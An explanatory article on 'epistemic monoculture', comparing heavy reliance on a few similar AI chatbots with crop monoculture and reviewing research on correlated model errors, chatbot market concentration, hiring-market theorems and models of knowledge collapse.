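# Epistemic monoculture: reliance on a few similar AI models, and what crop history says about diversity

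## What monoculture means for crops and for AI models

Monoculture is the practice of growing a single crop, or a single variety of it, over a large area. The word also describes many decision-makers relying on one computer model or on several very similar ones. Polyculture means growing different varieties, or using different models, side by side. The comparison has become more relevant now that more than a billion people use chatbots. These run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most users rely on the products of a few companies. Critics fear that users will be wrong about the same things at the same time, and that knowledge held by few people will fall out of use. Both fears have precedents in farming, where uniform planting has exposed whole harvests to one disease and displaced older local varieties.

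### Uniformity in the field

Growers have good reasons to choose monoculture. Plants of one kind need the same sowing date, spacing, feeding and harvest, so one set of machines can serve the whole farm and costs fall. In a well-managed field that suits the crop, a monoculture can also yield more than a mixture. A farmer who rotates crops, growing only wheat one year and only beans the next, still practises monoculture in each season. If every plant is susceptible to the same disease or pest, it can spread through the field with no resistant plants to slow it down. One grower may reasonably accept that risk, but a single disease can destroy a region's food supply when every grower there accepts the same risk.

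Most commercial fields contain a cultivar, a variety that people have bred for chosen traits and keep uniform from one generation to the next. A landrace is a local variety that generations of farmers have shaped by saving seed from the plants that did well on their land. It is genetically mixed, so its plants ripen at somewhat different times and differ in how they cope with drought or infection. This variation makes a landrace awkward to harvest by machine and usually less productive in good conditions, but it also makes it less likely that one disease will kill every plant.

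Crops can be uniform in species, in variety or in a single gene. A valley that grows only potatoes is uniform in species, but it may hold twenty varieties with different resistances. Ireland had much less protection in the 1840s because its poor depended heavily on one variety, the Lumper. Uniformity in a single gene is the hardest to see because a region can grow dozens of differently named varieties that all carry the same inherited weakness, as American maize growers discovered in 1970.

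AI has rough counterparts to all of these. Nearly all chatbots belong to one "species", the transformer, a design for neural networks. A variety corresponds to a particular model. A shared gene would be an ingredient common to models with different brand names. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that such an ingredient may come from overlapping training text from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, or the common architecture. The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to how many independent sources people have.

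### How the word reached knowledge and machines

In 1993 the Indian physicist and environmental campaigner Vandana Shiva applied the word "monoculture" to knowledge in her book *Monocultures of the Mind*, where she argued that a dominant way of knowing makes local ones disappear. In the 2000s, computer-security researchers debated whether the spread of one company's software, chiefly Microsoft's, would let a single attack disable most of the world's machines at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied the word to automated decisions such as hiring, and proved that reliance on one shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a sudden shock.

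The farming comparison is suggestive but proves nothing by itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say at the outset of *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that "a quick analogy with agriculture" should not convince anybody that algorithmic monoculture is bad.

Writers on LLMs have since used the term in two ways. Spiro uses "epistemic monoculture" for the loss of cognitive diversity that occurs when human forecasters defer to AI systems with the same failure modes. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, use "AI monoculture" for the concentration of the internet's knowledge in a handful of dominant models, and worry that the range of ideas will shrink. A definition covering both uses would be a state in which many people form beliefs with the help of the same few sources, so that their errors and omissions coincide. Concerns about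 shared errors and shared omissions rest on different evidence.

### Coinciding errors and disappearing knowledge

One claim is that people who use the same models will tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way, which is called correlated error. A crowd's average is often better than its members' guesses because some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes cancel. They don't cancel when everyone errs in the same direction. According to Spiro, harm follows only if the models have systematic biases, those biases are correlated across models (otherwise switching provider would restore diversity), and people absorb them.

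The other claim is that shared models push minority knowledge out of use. Minority knowledge is knowledge that few people hold or record, such as local knowledge, knowledge in minority languages, or unfashionable expert opinion. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes the worry as a combination of growing LLM adoption and homogenization, the process by which outputs or their users become more alike. The feared result is knowledge collapse, which Peterson (2025), quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), defines as a "progressive narrowing over time". *Narrowing the Horizon* adds that people might not look elsewhere because asking a chatbot is becoming easier than alternatives such as going to a library.

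Knowledge collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which models lose quality and rare content when developers repeatedly train them on model-written text. Knowledge collapse happens among people, and it could occur even with models that never degrade if people stopped consulting other sources.

Shared errors and the loss of minority views can each occur without the other. Three chatbots could present every school of thought on every subject and still all give the same wrong boiling point for some solvent. Chemists who rely on them would make the same mistake, though no minority view would have lost its place. Three other chatbots might never state a falsehood, but when asked how to store grain, each describes the method that most textbooks recommend, and none mentions a method that works well in one mountain district. After a generation in which the district's young people have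 asked the chatbots, nobody may remember the local method, even though the chatbots made no errors.

The same two problems can occur separately in farming. A blight can destroy a uniform crop even if a seed bank holds every old variety, and a landrace can vanish without any epidemic as farmers switch one by one to a more profitable cultivar. The two problems also need different remedies. A second chatbot with independent errors would help the chemists, but it would not help the mountain district if it also left out the local method.

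### Counting independent opinions

If a person asks three chatbots and they agree, how many opinions is that? Statisticians have an answer for a simple case. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity without a common bias, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the error of one source gives no hint of the error of another, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average error is then

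(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent sources the second bracket equals 1, and the variance falls to σ²/n. With correlated sources the bracket is larger than 1. Its name is the design effect, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's work of 1965. To find the number of fully independent sources that would give an equally reliable average, call that number m, set σ²/m equal to the expression above, and solve for m. The result is the effective number:

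**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For three sources with ρ = 0.2, this gives 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. With ρ = 0.8, it gives 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, so consulting all three provides only about 15% more independent evidence than consulting one.

Adding sources does not solve the problem. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by n gives 1 / (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and the expression approaches 1/ρ, which it cannot exceed however many sources are added.

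| Number of sources | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.8, going from three sources to a hundred raises the effective number of opinions by about 0.1. Keeping three sources but cutting ρ to 0.2 nearly doubles it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to LLM "judges", models that pick the better of two answers. Their main group of ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. They warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. On one set of 400 comparisons, three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.41, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven,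 which included weaker models, had an effective number of 3.83 and was right 91.5% of the time. Greater independence is useful, but it does not always make up for lower accuracy. A single average of ρ can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

The formula requires the correlation between models' errors, but some studies use the correlation between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* had five models evaluate each software package, and compared the variance of their combined verdicts with the variance expected if the verdicts were independent. The observed variance was 1.17 against an expected 0.378, a design effect of about 3.1, which makes the five models worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.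 But five flawless models would agree on every package because they were all correct, and the calculation would count them as one.

Even a comparison of errors requires a choice of baseline, because some questions are hard for everybody and two unrelated sources will both tend to fail on them. For this reason, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one thinks independence should look like, and on which models and questions one includes. A reported ρ therefore describes a particular set of models on a particular set of questions, and it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to everything people ask.

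### Counting what stays in circulation

The effective number of opinions is of little use for measuring lost minority knowledge, since an omission need not be an error. For that, researchers can borrow from ecology, where a similar question arises: a meadow with two species is hardly diverse if nearly every plant belongs to one of them. Hill–Shannon diversity takes account of such unevenness. It is the exponential of the entropy of a distribution:

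**diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)**

Here pᵢ is the share of item i, and the sum runs over all items. If k items are equally common, the result is k. Otherwise, it is the number of equally common items that would be just as diverse.

If answers to a question are split evenly between two claims, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, and the diversity is 2.0. If 90% give one claim and 10% the other, the entropy falls to 0.325 and the diversity to about 1.4. Both claims are still available, but the answers are only as diverse as if there were about 1.4 equally common claims.

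The measure barely changes when rare minority knowledge disappears. When two claims are split 99 to 1, diversity is already down to 1.06, so losing the rarer claim entirely would lower it by only 0.06. A study could therefore report almost no change in diversity over a period in which the last trace of some local practice disappeared. The measure also doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so a false rumour that gains ground on a well-supported claim raises diversity just as a neglected discovery would.

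### Which models people use

Chatbot use is heavily concentrated at the end of 2026, though the degree depends on the measure. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers web traffic in 37 countries up to March 2026. It counts users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as essentially all web chatbot users in those countries, because people who visit other chatbot sites nearly always visit one of these three too. On average, 28% of the population used them in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier.

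The marketing firm Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compiles more recent estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb. In October, ChatGPT had 56.6% of web visits to seven large chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Applied to all seven shares, the Hill–Shannon formula gives about 3.3, equivalent to a little over three equally popular services. The same calculation gives about 2.4 for February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits, so by this measure use has spread out.

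Counting phone app sessions changes the shares. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that combines web and app sessions for six chatbots in September 2026. ChatGPT had more than 81% of them and no rival reached 10%, so the Hill–Shannon figure can be at most about 2.2. The companies' own user totals are closer together. Momentic cites OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's parent company puts the Gemini app at 1 billion users. Neither total measures how often people use the service.

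China is a separate market. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, received 73.2% of September visits from China to the seven chatbots in Momentic's data, and domestic services outside that group, such as Doubao, are even larger. A worldwide share therefore doesn't show that usage is concentrated separately in at least two regions.

None of these figures measures the number of independent sources. Three equally popular chatbots with an error correlation of 0.8 would still be equivalent to 1.15 independent opinions, and only for people who consult all three. According to the agency Salience's summary of a 2026 Similarweb report, ChatGPT has 494 million users, Gemini has 310 million and Claude has 86 million, but only 29 million people use all three, or about one in seventeen ChatGPT users.

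## The view that shared models make people err together

Few people compare chatbots, so most users get a model's mistakes without a second opinion. Critics often accept that the model is more accurate than what its users relied on before, but they object that its remaining mistakes reach every user, so a rare failure can affect them all at once. Even without such a failure, a group may make worse choices than it would with varied advice, and it may never retry a good option that looked bad early on.

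### One failure for everybody

Suppose 100 banks each assess loans with their own model, and every model has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, one bank fails in an average year, and ten or more fail in the same year about once in 13 million years. Now suppose all 100 banks use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The long-run average is still one failed bank a year, but all 100 banks fail together about once a century.

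The second arrangement is worse if damage grows faster than the number of failures. Customers of one failed bank can borrow elsewhere, but not if every bank has misjudged the same loans. A farmer whose crop fails can likewise buy grain from a neighbour, unless the neighbour grew the same variety. A shared model is also harder to check in years without failures, because no bank has a different model whose disagreement could reveal an error.

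The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole, adds that similar models could make firms lose money at the same time and amplify market reactions. Neither reports that this has already happened. For a precedent, Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

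Earlier warnings about Microsoft's software rested on the same argument, and in 2003 seven security experts explicitly drew the comparison with farming. According to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, the trade group that commissioned their paper had members who objected to Microsoft's market power, but the paper's reasoning doesn't depend on who paid for it.

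If a shared model is more accurate in ordinary years, those gains may still be worth an occasional disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether sharing a model does make ordinary years better.

### A loss without any shock

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm chooses either its own private ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its own.

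The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either list is still worth more on average than the candidate in second place on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since a less discerning rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

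If both hold, then for any accuracy of the private rankings, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does. Yet if both adopt it, the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has good reason to take it.

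An independent second ranking helps because of the first condition. If both firms use one list, the second firm always gets that list's runner-up. If the second firm has its own list, it gets its runner-up only when both lists have the same top candidate. Otherwise it can hire its first choice, who is better on average than its runner-up. By the same logic, a committee that wants to hire two people should hire its favourite, then meet again the next day and rank the rest afresh, provided the second ranking is independent of the first.

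In a small example of the mechanism, candidates A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. The true order has weight 1, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's weight by q, a number between 0 and 1, so a smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Here q is 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one. The probability of each of the six possible rankings is its weight divided by the sum of all six weights.

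| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Private ranking (q = 0.5) | Shared ranking (q = 0.46) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | q | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | q | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | q² | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | q² | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | q³ | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The firm that hires first does better with the shared ranking, which gives it a hire worth 7.358 on average, compared with 7.143 from a private ranking.

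If both firms use the shared ranking, the second firm gets the candidate in second place. A and C are equally likely to be there, so that candidate is worth exactly 5 on average, and a more accurate ranking wouldn't change this. The joint value is 7.358 + 5 = 12.358.

If both firms use private rankings, the first firm hires A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. The second firm then hires from its own ranking, and its hire is worth on average 3.333 if A is taken, 7.619 if B is taken and 8.333 if C is taken. Weighted by those probabilities, the second hire is worth 5.272 on average, which brings the average total for the two firms to 12.415.

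Each firm still prefers the shared ranking. The next table gives the average value of a firm's hire before the firm knows whether it will choose first.

| This firm uses | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private ranking | 6.207 | 6.144 |
| The shared ranking | 6.383 | 6.179 |

The shared ranking gives a firm the higher value in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with 6.179 instead of 6.207. Their joint value is highest, at 12.527, when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other uses a private one, but neither firm wants to be the one with the private ranking.

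The loss is only 0.057, less than 0.5% of the joint value. It also depends on the shared ranking being only a little better than the private ones. With private rankings at q = 0.5, the paradox occurs only if q for the shared ranking is between about 0.45 and 0.468. If the shared ranking is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival has adopted it would rather keep its own list, and if it is more accurate, the two firms together do better by sharing it. The loss in this example is at most about 0.8%.

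The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. In another, where the errors follow a normal distribution, the loss is about 4%. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, where a ranking forms by drawing one candidate at a time from those who remain, the runner-up on an old ranking is as good a choice as the top candidate on a new one, so independence brings no benefit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms' free choices can at most halve their joint value in a generalised version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model where no candidate has negative value.

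The theorem shows that a more accurate shared source need not improve results in normal times, but it gives little reason to expect large losses. It is also about competition for things that only one party can have. Two chemists who look up a solvent's boiling point lose nothing by getting the same correct answer. But if two investors ask the same chatbot which start-up to buy, they are more like the firms in the model, because the second may find that the first has already bought it.

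### When there are many evaluators

Independence can matter much more when many firms compete. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. All firms want the same people, but they see only estimates of each applicant's true value, with random noise added. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

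Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant. Under polyculture, each firm forms its own, so an applicant gets a job if the highest of their estimates clears the cutoff. Judging applicants by their highest estimate can work very well. Suppose Alice's true value is 0.7, Bob's is 0.6, and the noise in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A single firm will rate Bob above Alice about 40% of the time. With 100 firms, Alice's highest estimate will almost certainly be close to 1.2 and Bob's close to 1.1, and the chance that Bob's is higher falls below 1 in 50,000.

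Peng and Garg proved that when firms judge applicants independently, the jobs go to only the most valuable applicants as the number of firms grows. Under monoculture, where firms share one algorithm, adding firms doesn't reduce hiring errors. With enough firms, crude independent judgements therefore produce better hires than a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is much more accurate than any single judgement.

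The result holds if very large errors are rare enough, as they are with normally distributed or bounded noise. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are fairly common, reverses it. An applicant's highest estimate then mostly reflects one evaluator's huge overestimate. As the number of evaluators grows, the market approaches a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of success, regardless of ability.

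The reversal arises because an applicant in this market needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. Averaging the estimates would still identify the better applicant if the noise has a finite mean. Independent opinions are therefore most dangerous when a single large error can decide the outcome, as when a writer sends a poor manuscript to a hundred publishers and needs only one to accept it.

Polyculture has drawbacks even with well-behaved noise. It favors people who can apply to many firms, since each application is another chance at a high estimate, and this makes it harder for the market to pick out the most able applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, polyculture also sends more applicants to firms they like less, whereas everyone hired under monoculture gets their first-choice firm. The number of people without jobs is the same either way.

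### Options that nobody tries again

People also learn from the results of earlier choices, and a shared record can discourage them from trying something that deserves another chance. Hedden and Raghavan, who reject or qualify most objections to monoculture, call this one "perhaps the most compelling".

They study it with a two-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial named after slot machines. Two options have different, unknown probabilities of success. People arrive one after another, look at the record of past results, and choose the option with the higher average so far, never trying the other just to learn more about it.

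Growers might have two treatments for a diseased vine, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 60% of the time, and have tried each once. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the better treatment failed and the worse one worked. In that case, the recorded averages are 0% and 100%, so the next grower chooses the worse treatment, and so does everyone after. Its average will drift down towards 60% but can never reach zero, so no one tries the better treatment again.

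Under monoculture, everyone consults and adds to one record. Under polyculture, k groups start with the same few trials but then keep separate records. Hedden and Raghavan ask whether an observer who eventually sees all the results could tell which option is better.

Let w be the probability that a group abandons the better option for good, given the starting trials. Over a long enough period, a single pooled group misleads the observer with probability w. With k separate groups, the observer is misled only if all of them abandon the better option, which has probability wᵏ. For w = 0.2 and three groups, the risk falls from 20% to 0.8%. If one group sticks with the better option while another sticks with the worse, the combined records contain plenty of trials of both, so the observer can tell which is better. In general, the theorem shows that over a sufficiently long period, monoculture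 is more likely than polyculture to leave society unable to identify the better option.

Each separate group is still as likely as the pooled group to get stuck on the worse treatment. With w = 0.2, a fifth of the groups do so on average, and their members keep using it until someone compares the records. Separation therefore helps only if someone eventually does. It also doesn't protect against bad luck in the shared starting trials. If those trials were the misleading pair in the vine example, all the groups would make the same mistake.

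Several other conditions weaken the argument. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some options with lower estimated quality to learn about them. Even without such experiments, varied tastes, a few risk-takers or some people who ignore recommendations can generate enough trials. In hiring, competition forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person and most must go further down the list. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring from 100 candidates, polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture, but a shared system that pooled all the groups' starting information did at least as well as polyculture.

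The model also assumes that every result is recorded. A grower who follows a chatbot's advice and loses the vine may never report the loss, and without such reports even a well-designed shared system would have little to learn from.

### Different models with the same ingredients

These arguments are simplest when everyone uses one model. Several companies offer chatbots, so the arguments apply to the public as a whole only if different models tend to fail in the same cases. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason to expect this. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems will more often fail the same people if they share components, such as training data or a base model that developers adapt to many tasks.

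Shared data can have this effect even if every model is accurate overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified applicants missing by chance from a dataset. The dataset then contains no evidence that such people are qualified, so every model trained on it may reject the same person. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and the dataset is a random sample of 1,000 people, the chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Ten models trained on that sample would all have the same gap. If each had its own random sample of 1,000, the chance that every sample missed the group would be about 1 in 22,000.

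Training another model on the same data can't supply the missing evidence. In this example, cutting the chance of a gap from 37% to 1% would take about 4.6 times as much data. But a fresh run on the same data can help with errors that come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values. If a fifth of runs misjudge a particular applicant because of such choices, the chance that five independent runs all do so is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for learning methods whose results depend mainly on the random choices and hardly at all on the sample. Two models from different companies could therefore have quite different weaknesses and still share a blind spot.

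Bommasani and colleagues tested their hypothesis by measuring how often every model fails the same person and dividing this by the rate expected if the models failed independently. Two models that each fail 10% of people would both fail the same person 1% of the time if their failures were independent. If this actually happens 3% of the time, the ratio is 3.

Their first experiments used German credit records and US census data. Small models predicted different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Shared records generally produced a higher ratio, although the models' individual error rates were nearly identical either way. Since the tasks were also the same, the difference is hard to attribute to some people being difficult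 to classify. The gap closed as the datasets grew. The separate samples also came from a single source, so the experiments could not show how much models would gain from sources that leave out different things.

Sharing a base model gave mixed results. With language models, the lightest form of adaptation, which left the base model unchanged, produced the most joint failures, as the hypothesis predicts. With image models, those built from scratch failed together more often than those adapted from a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models built from scratch all picked up the quirks of one collection of celebrity photographs, while the base model had already learned from a far larger set of images. If so, a shared base model can make joint failures less common when the alternative is separate models trained on the same narrow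 data.

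## The view that a few models push out minority knowledge

Training text can leave out what a small group of people knows, just as a dataset can lack examples of the group itself. Critics who fear that such knowledge will disappear point more to the slow replacement of local crop varieties than to crop epidemics. When those varieties were replaced, much of the knowledge of how to grow and use them was lost too.

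### Uniform seed and uniform thinking

Shiva (1993), in *Monocultures of the Mind*, argued that uniform seed and uniform knowledge spread together, because whatever the dominant system does not count goes unnoticed. One of her examples is bathua, a leafy green rich in vitamin A that grows among wheat in India. Villagers eat it, but intensive wheat farmers treat it as a weed and kill it with herbicide. A tally of wheat yields then includes the extra wheat but not the lost bathua. Once the plant has gone from the fields, young people have little reason to learn how to pick or cook it.

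Shiva compares this to the way Argentina's dictatorship made its opponents disappear. She argues that the dominant system first removes local knowledge "by simply not seeing it". If someone then draws attention to it, experts dismiss it as "primitive" or "unscientific". Her argument explains how a loss could go unnoticed, but it doesn't measure the loss. Many farmers also had good reasons of their own to change crops.

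In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the farming comparison to laboratories. They fear "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools because these produce results quickly. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on self-reports, which are easy to collect online, and less on observing behaviour. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to cause a similar shift away from questions that depend on context and are hard to put into numbers.

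Scientists might not notice this narrowing, because many new findings could give them what Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth", where they believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis but are testing only those that AI can handle. Better models would not solve this, since more productive tools would attract even more of the research. Messeri and Crockett also describe a "monoculture of knowers", in which people mistake the standpoint built into an AI tool for a neutral one. They don't oppose all use of AI in research. They warn about where current incentives lead, but they don't measure how far science has already narrowed.

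### From a thin record to a missing answer

The mountain district's method of storing grain shows how this could happen outside science. Few people ever wrote the method down, so models have little text about it to learn from. *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, an essay by a researcher at Cornell University, argues that English and Western institutions dominated the early internet and left "whole worlds of human knowledge" undigitised. Even written knowledge can have little influence on models if it is in a language other than English. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that models reflect English sources more than local-language ones on topics specific to a country.

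Models then favour the common answer. Suppose a chatbot's next word will determine which storage method it describes, with a 90% probability for the textbook method and 10% for the mountain method. Developers can make a model's answers more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so the mountain method's probability falls from 10% to 1.2%.

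Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review evidence that training itself has a similar effect, since it rewards patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise. Later training on human ratings tends to reduce variety further. They argue that models therefore drift towards the norms of wealthy, educated, English-speaking people, in ways of reasoning as well as in facts. For example, children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. A model that always grouped animals by biological category would be factually correct, but it would teach only one of these ways of thinking.

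Next, users stop looking elsewhere. *Narrowing the Horizon* links this to agenda-setting, people's tendency to see whatever they hear about most as important. Sourati and colleagues cite a related finding that people who recall an event together reinforce the details that come up and forget the ones nobody mentions. A chatbot could have this effect on millions of people at once.

Young farmers who have only heard of the textbook method will not practise the mountain one, teach it to their children or write about it, so later models will learn from text in which it is even rarer. Labelling AI-written text would not fully break this loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a journalist who asks a chatbot for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided has still passed on the chatbot's list, and that no AI detector would flag the article. Writers who all relied on Google's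 top results did something similar, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

None of these works follows a single piece of knowledge through the whole sequence. The evidence is for separate steps, and researchers have used formal models to work out what happens when the steps combine.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

People who see that an important idea is being neglected might look for it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses a simulation to test when this would be enough to keep knowledge from narrowing.

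The simulation represents all knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, a person can learn in the traditional way, use AI or do nothing. Traditional learning, such as research in an archive, gives a random draw from the whole curve. Using AI takes fewer resources, but its draws come only from the middle. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge, which the simulation turns into a second curve and compares with the true one.

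People earn more the closer their draw brings public knowledge to the truth, much as an inventor profits from a patent. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable when others neglect them. People can't know in advance what a draw will be worth, so they estimate its value from the rewards in earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know. From then on, both kinds of learning sample only from that range, which may be narrower than before.

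Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical curves) to 1 (curves that don't overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper (about 2.3 times as large, before rounding), and 0.40 when AI was 50% cheaper.

The narrowing was milder when people learned quickly from past rewards that unusual ideas had become valuable. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails and then stayed stable. In the default version, AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which for a normal curve is about 45% of all knowledge. When it left out only what lay beyond two standard deviations, or about 5%, the narrowing was minimal.

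The figure of 2.3 therefore describes an AI source that omits nearly half of what there is to know, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. On the other hand, the simulation's assumption that people profit from recovering neglected ideas is optimistic. A farmer who preserves an old storage method, for example, rarely receives anything like a patent fee.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

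The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar have since modelled what happens when people gain little from contributing to shared knowledge (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, 2026). They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both. A person who studies a problem learns about their own case and adds a little to general knowledge. For instance, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug can post the solution online, but strangers get most of the benefit.

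In the model, AI gives accurate advice about the individual case, so people study less. Each person is better off at first, but people add less to the stock of general knowledge, while changes in the world keep making old knowledge obsolete. With less general knowledge, studying also becomes less rewarding, so people study even less. If the stock falls below a tipping point, it shrinks towards zero, and even excellent advice about the individual case becomes useless because nobody has the background to apply it.

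Whether such a tipping point exists depends on how readily people change their effort. The cost of effort e is eᵅ/α, with α greater than 1, so a low α means people respond strongly to a change in rewards. When general knowledge X is already scarce, the effort needed to keep it level is roughly proportional to X², while the effort people choose is roughly proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is 1.2, that power is 2.5. Halving X then cuts the effort needed to 25% of its former level but cuts actual effort to about 18%, so X keeps falling. If α is 1.5, actual effort falls only to 50%, which is more than the 25% needed, so X recovers.

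When α is below 1.25, a community could lose its general knowledge even without AI if its stock of that knowledge fell low enough. More accurate AI raises the level at which this happens, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse becomes inevitable. Larger communities are safer because they pool the discoveries of more people. The model therefore implies that a small community with its own body of knowledge would lose it at a lower level of AI accuracy than a large one would, although the model doesn't single out minority knowledge.

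Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This supports the claim that people contribute less when AI can answer their questions. But both sites are huge and well preserved, so these declines do not show that any knowledge has disappeared.

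The proposed remedy, as described in Stone Center's research summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), is a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. It also objects that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured how strongly effort responds to AI, and that their main model assumes AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension, where some general knowledge survives even in the worst case. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model vanishes before the next one arrives. Older people can actually pass on what they know for decades, but that helps only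 if someone younger wants to learn it.

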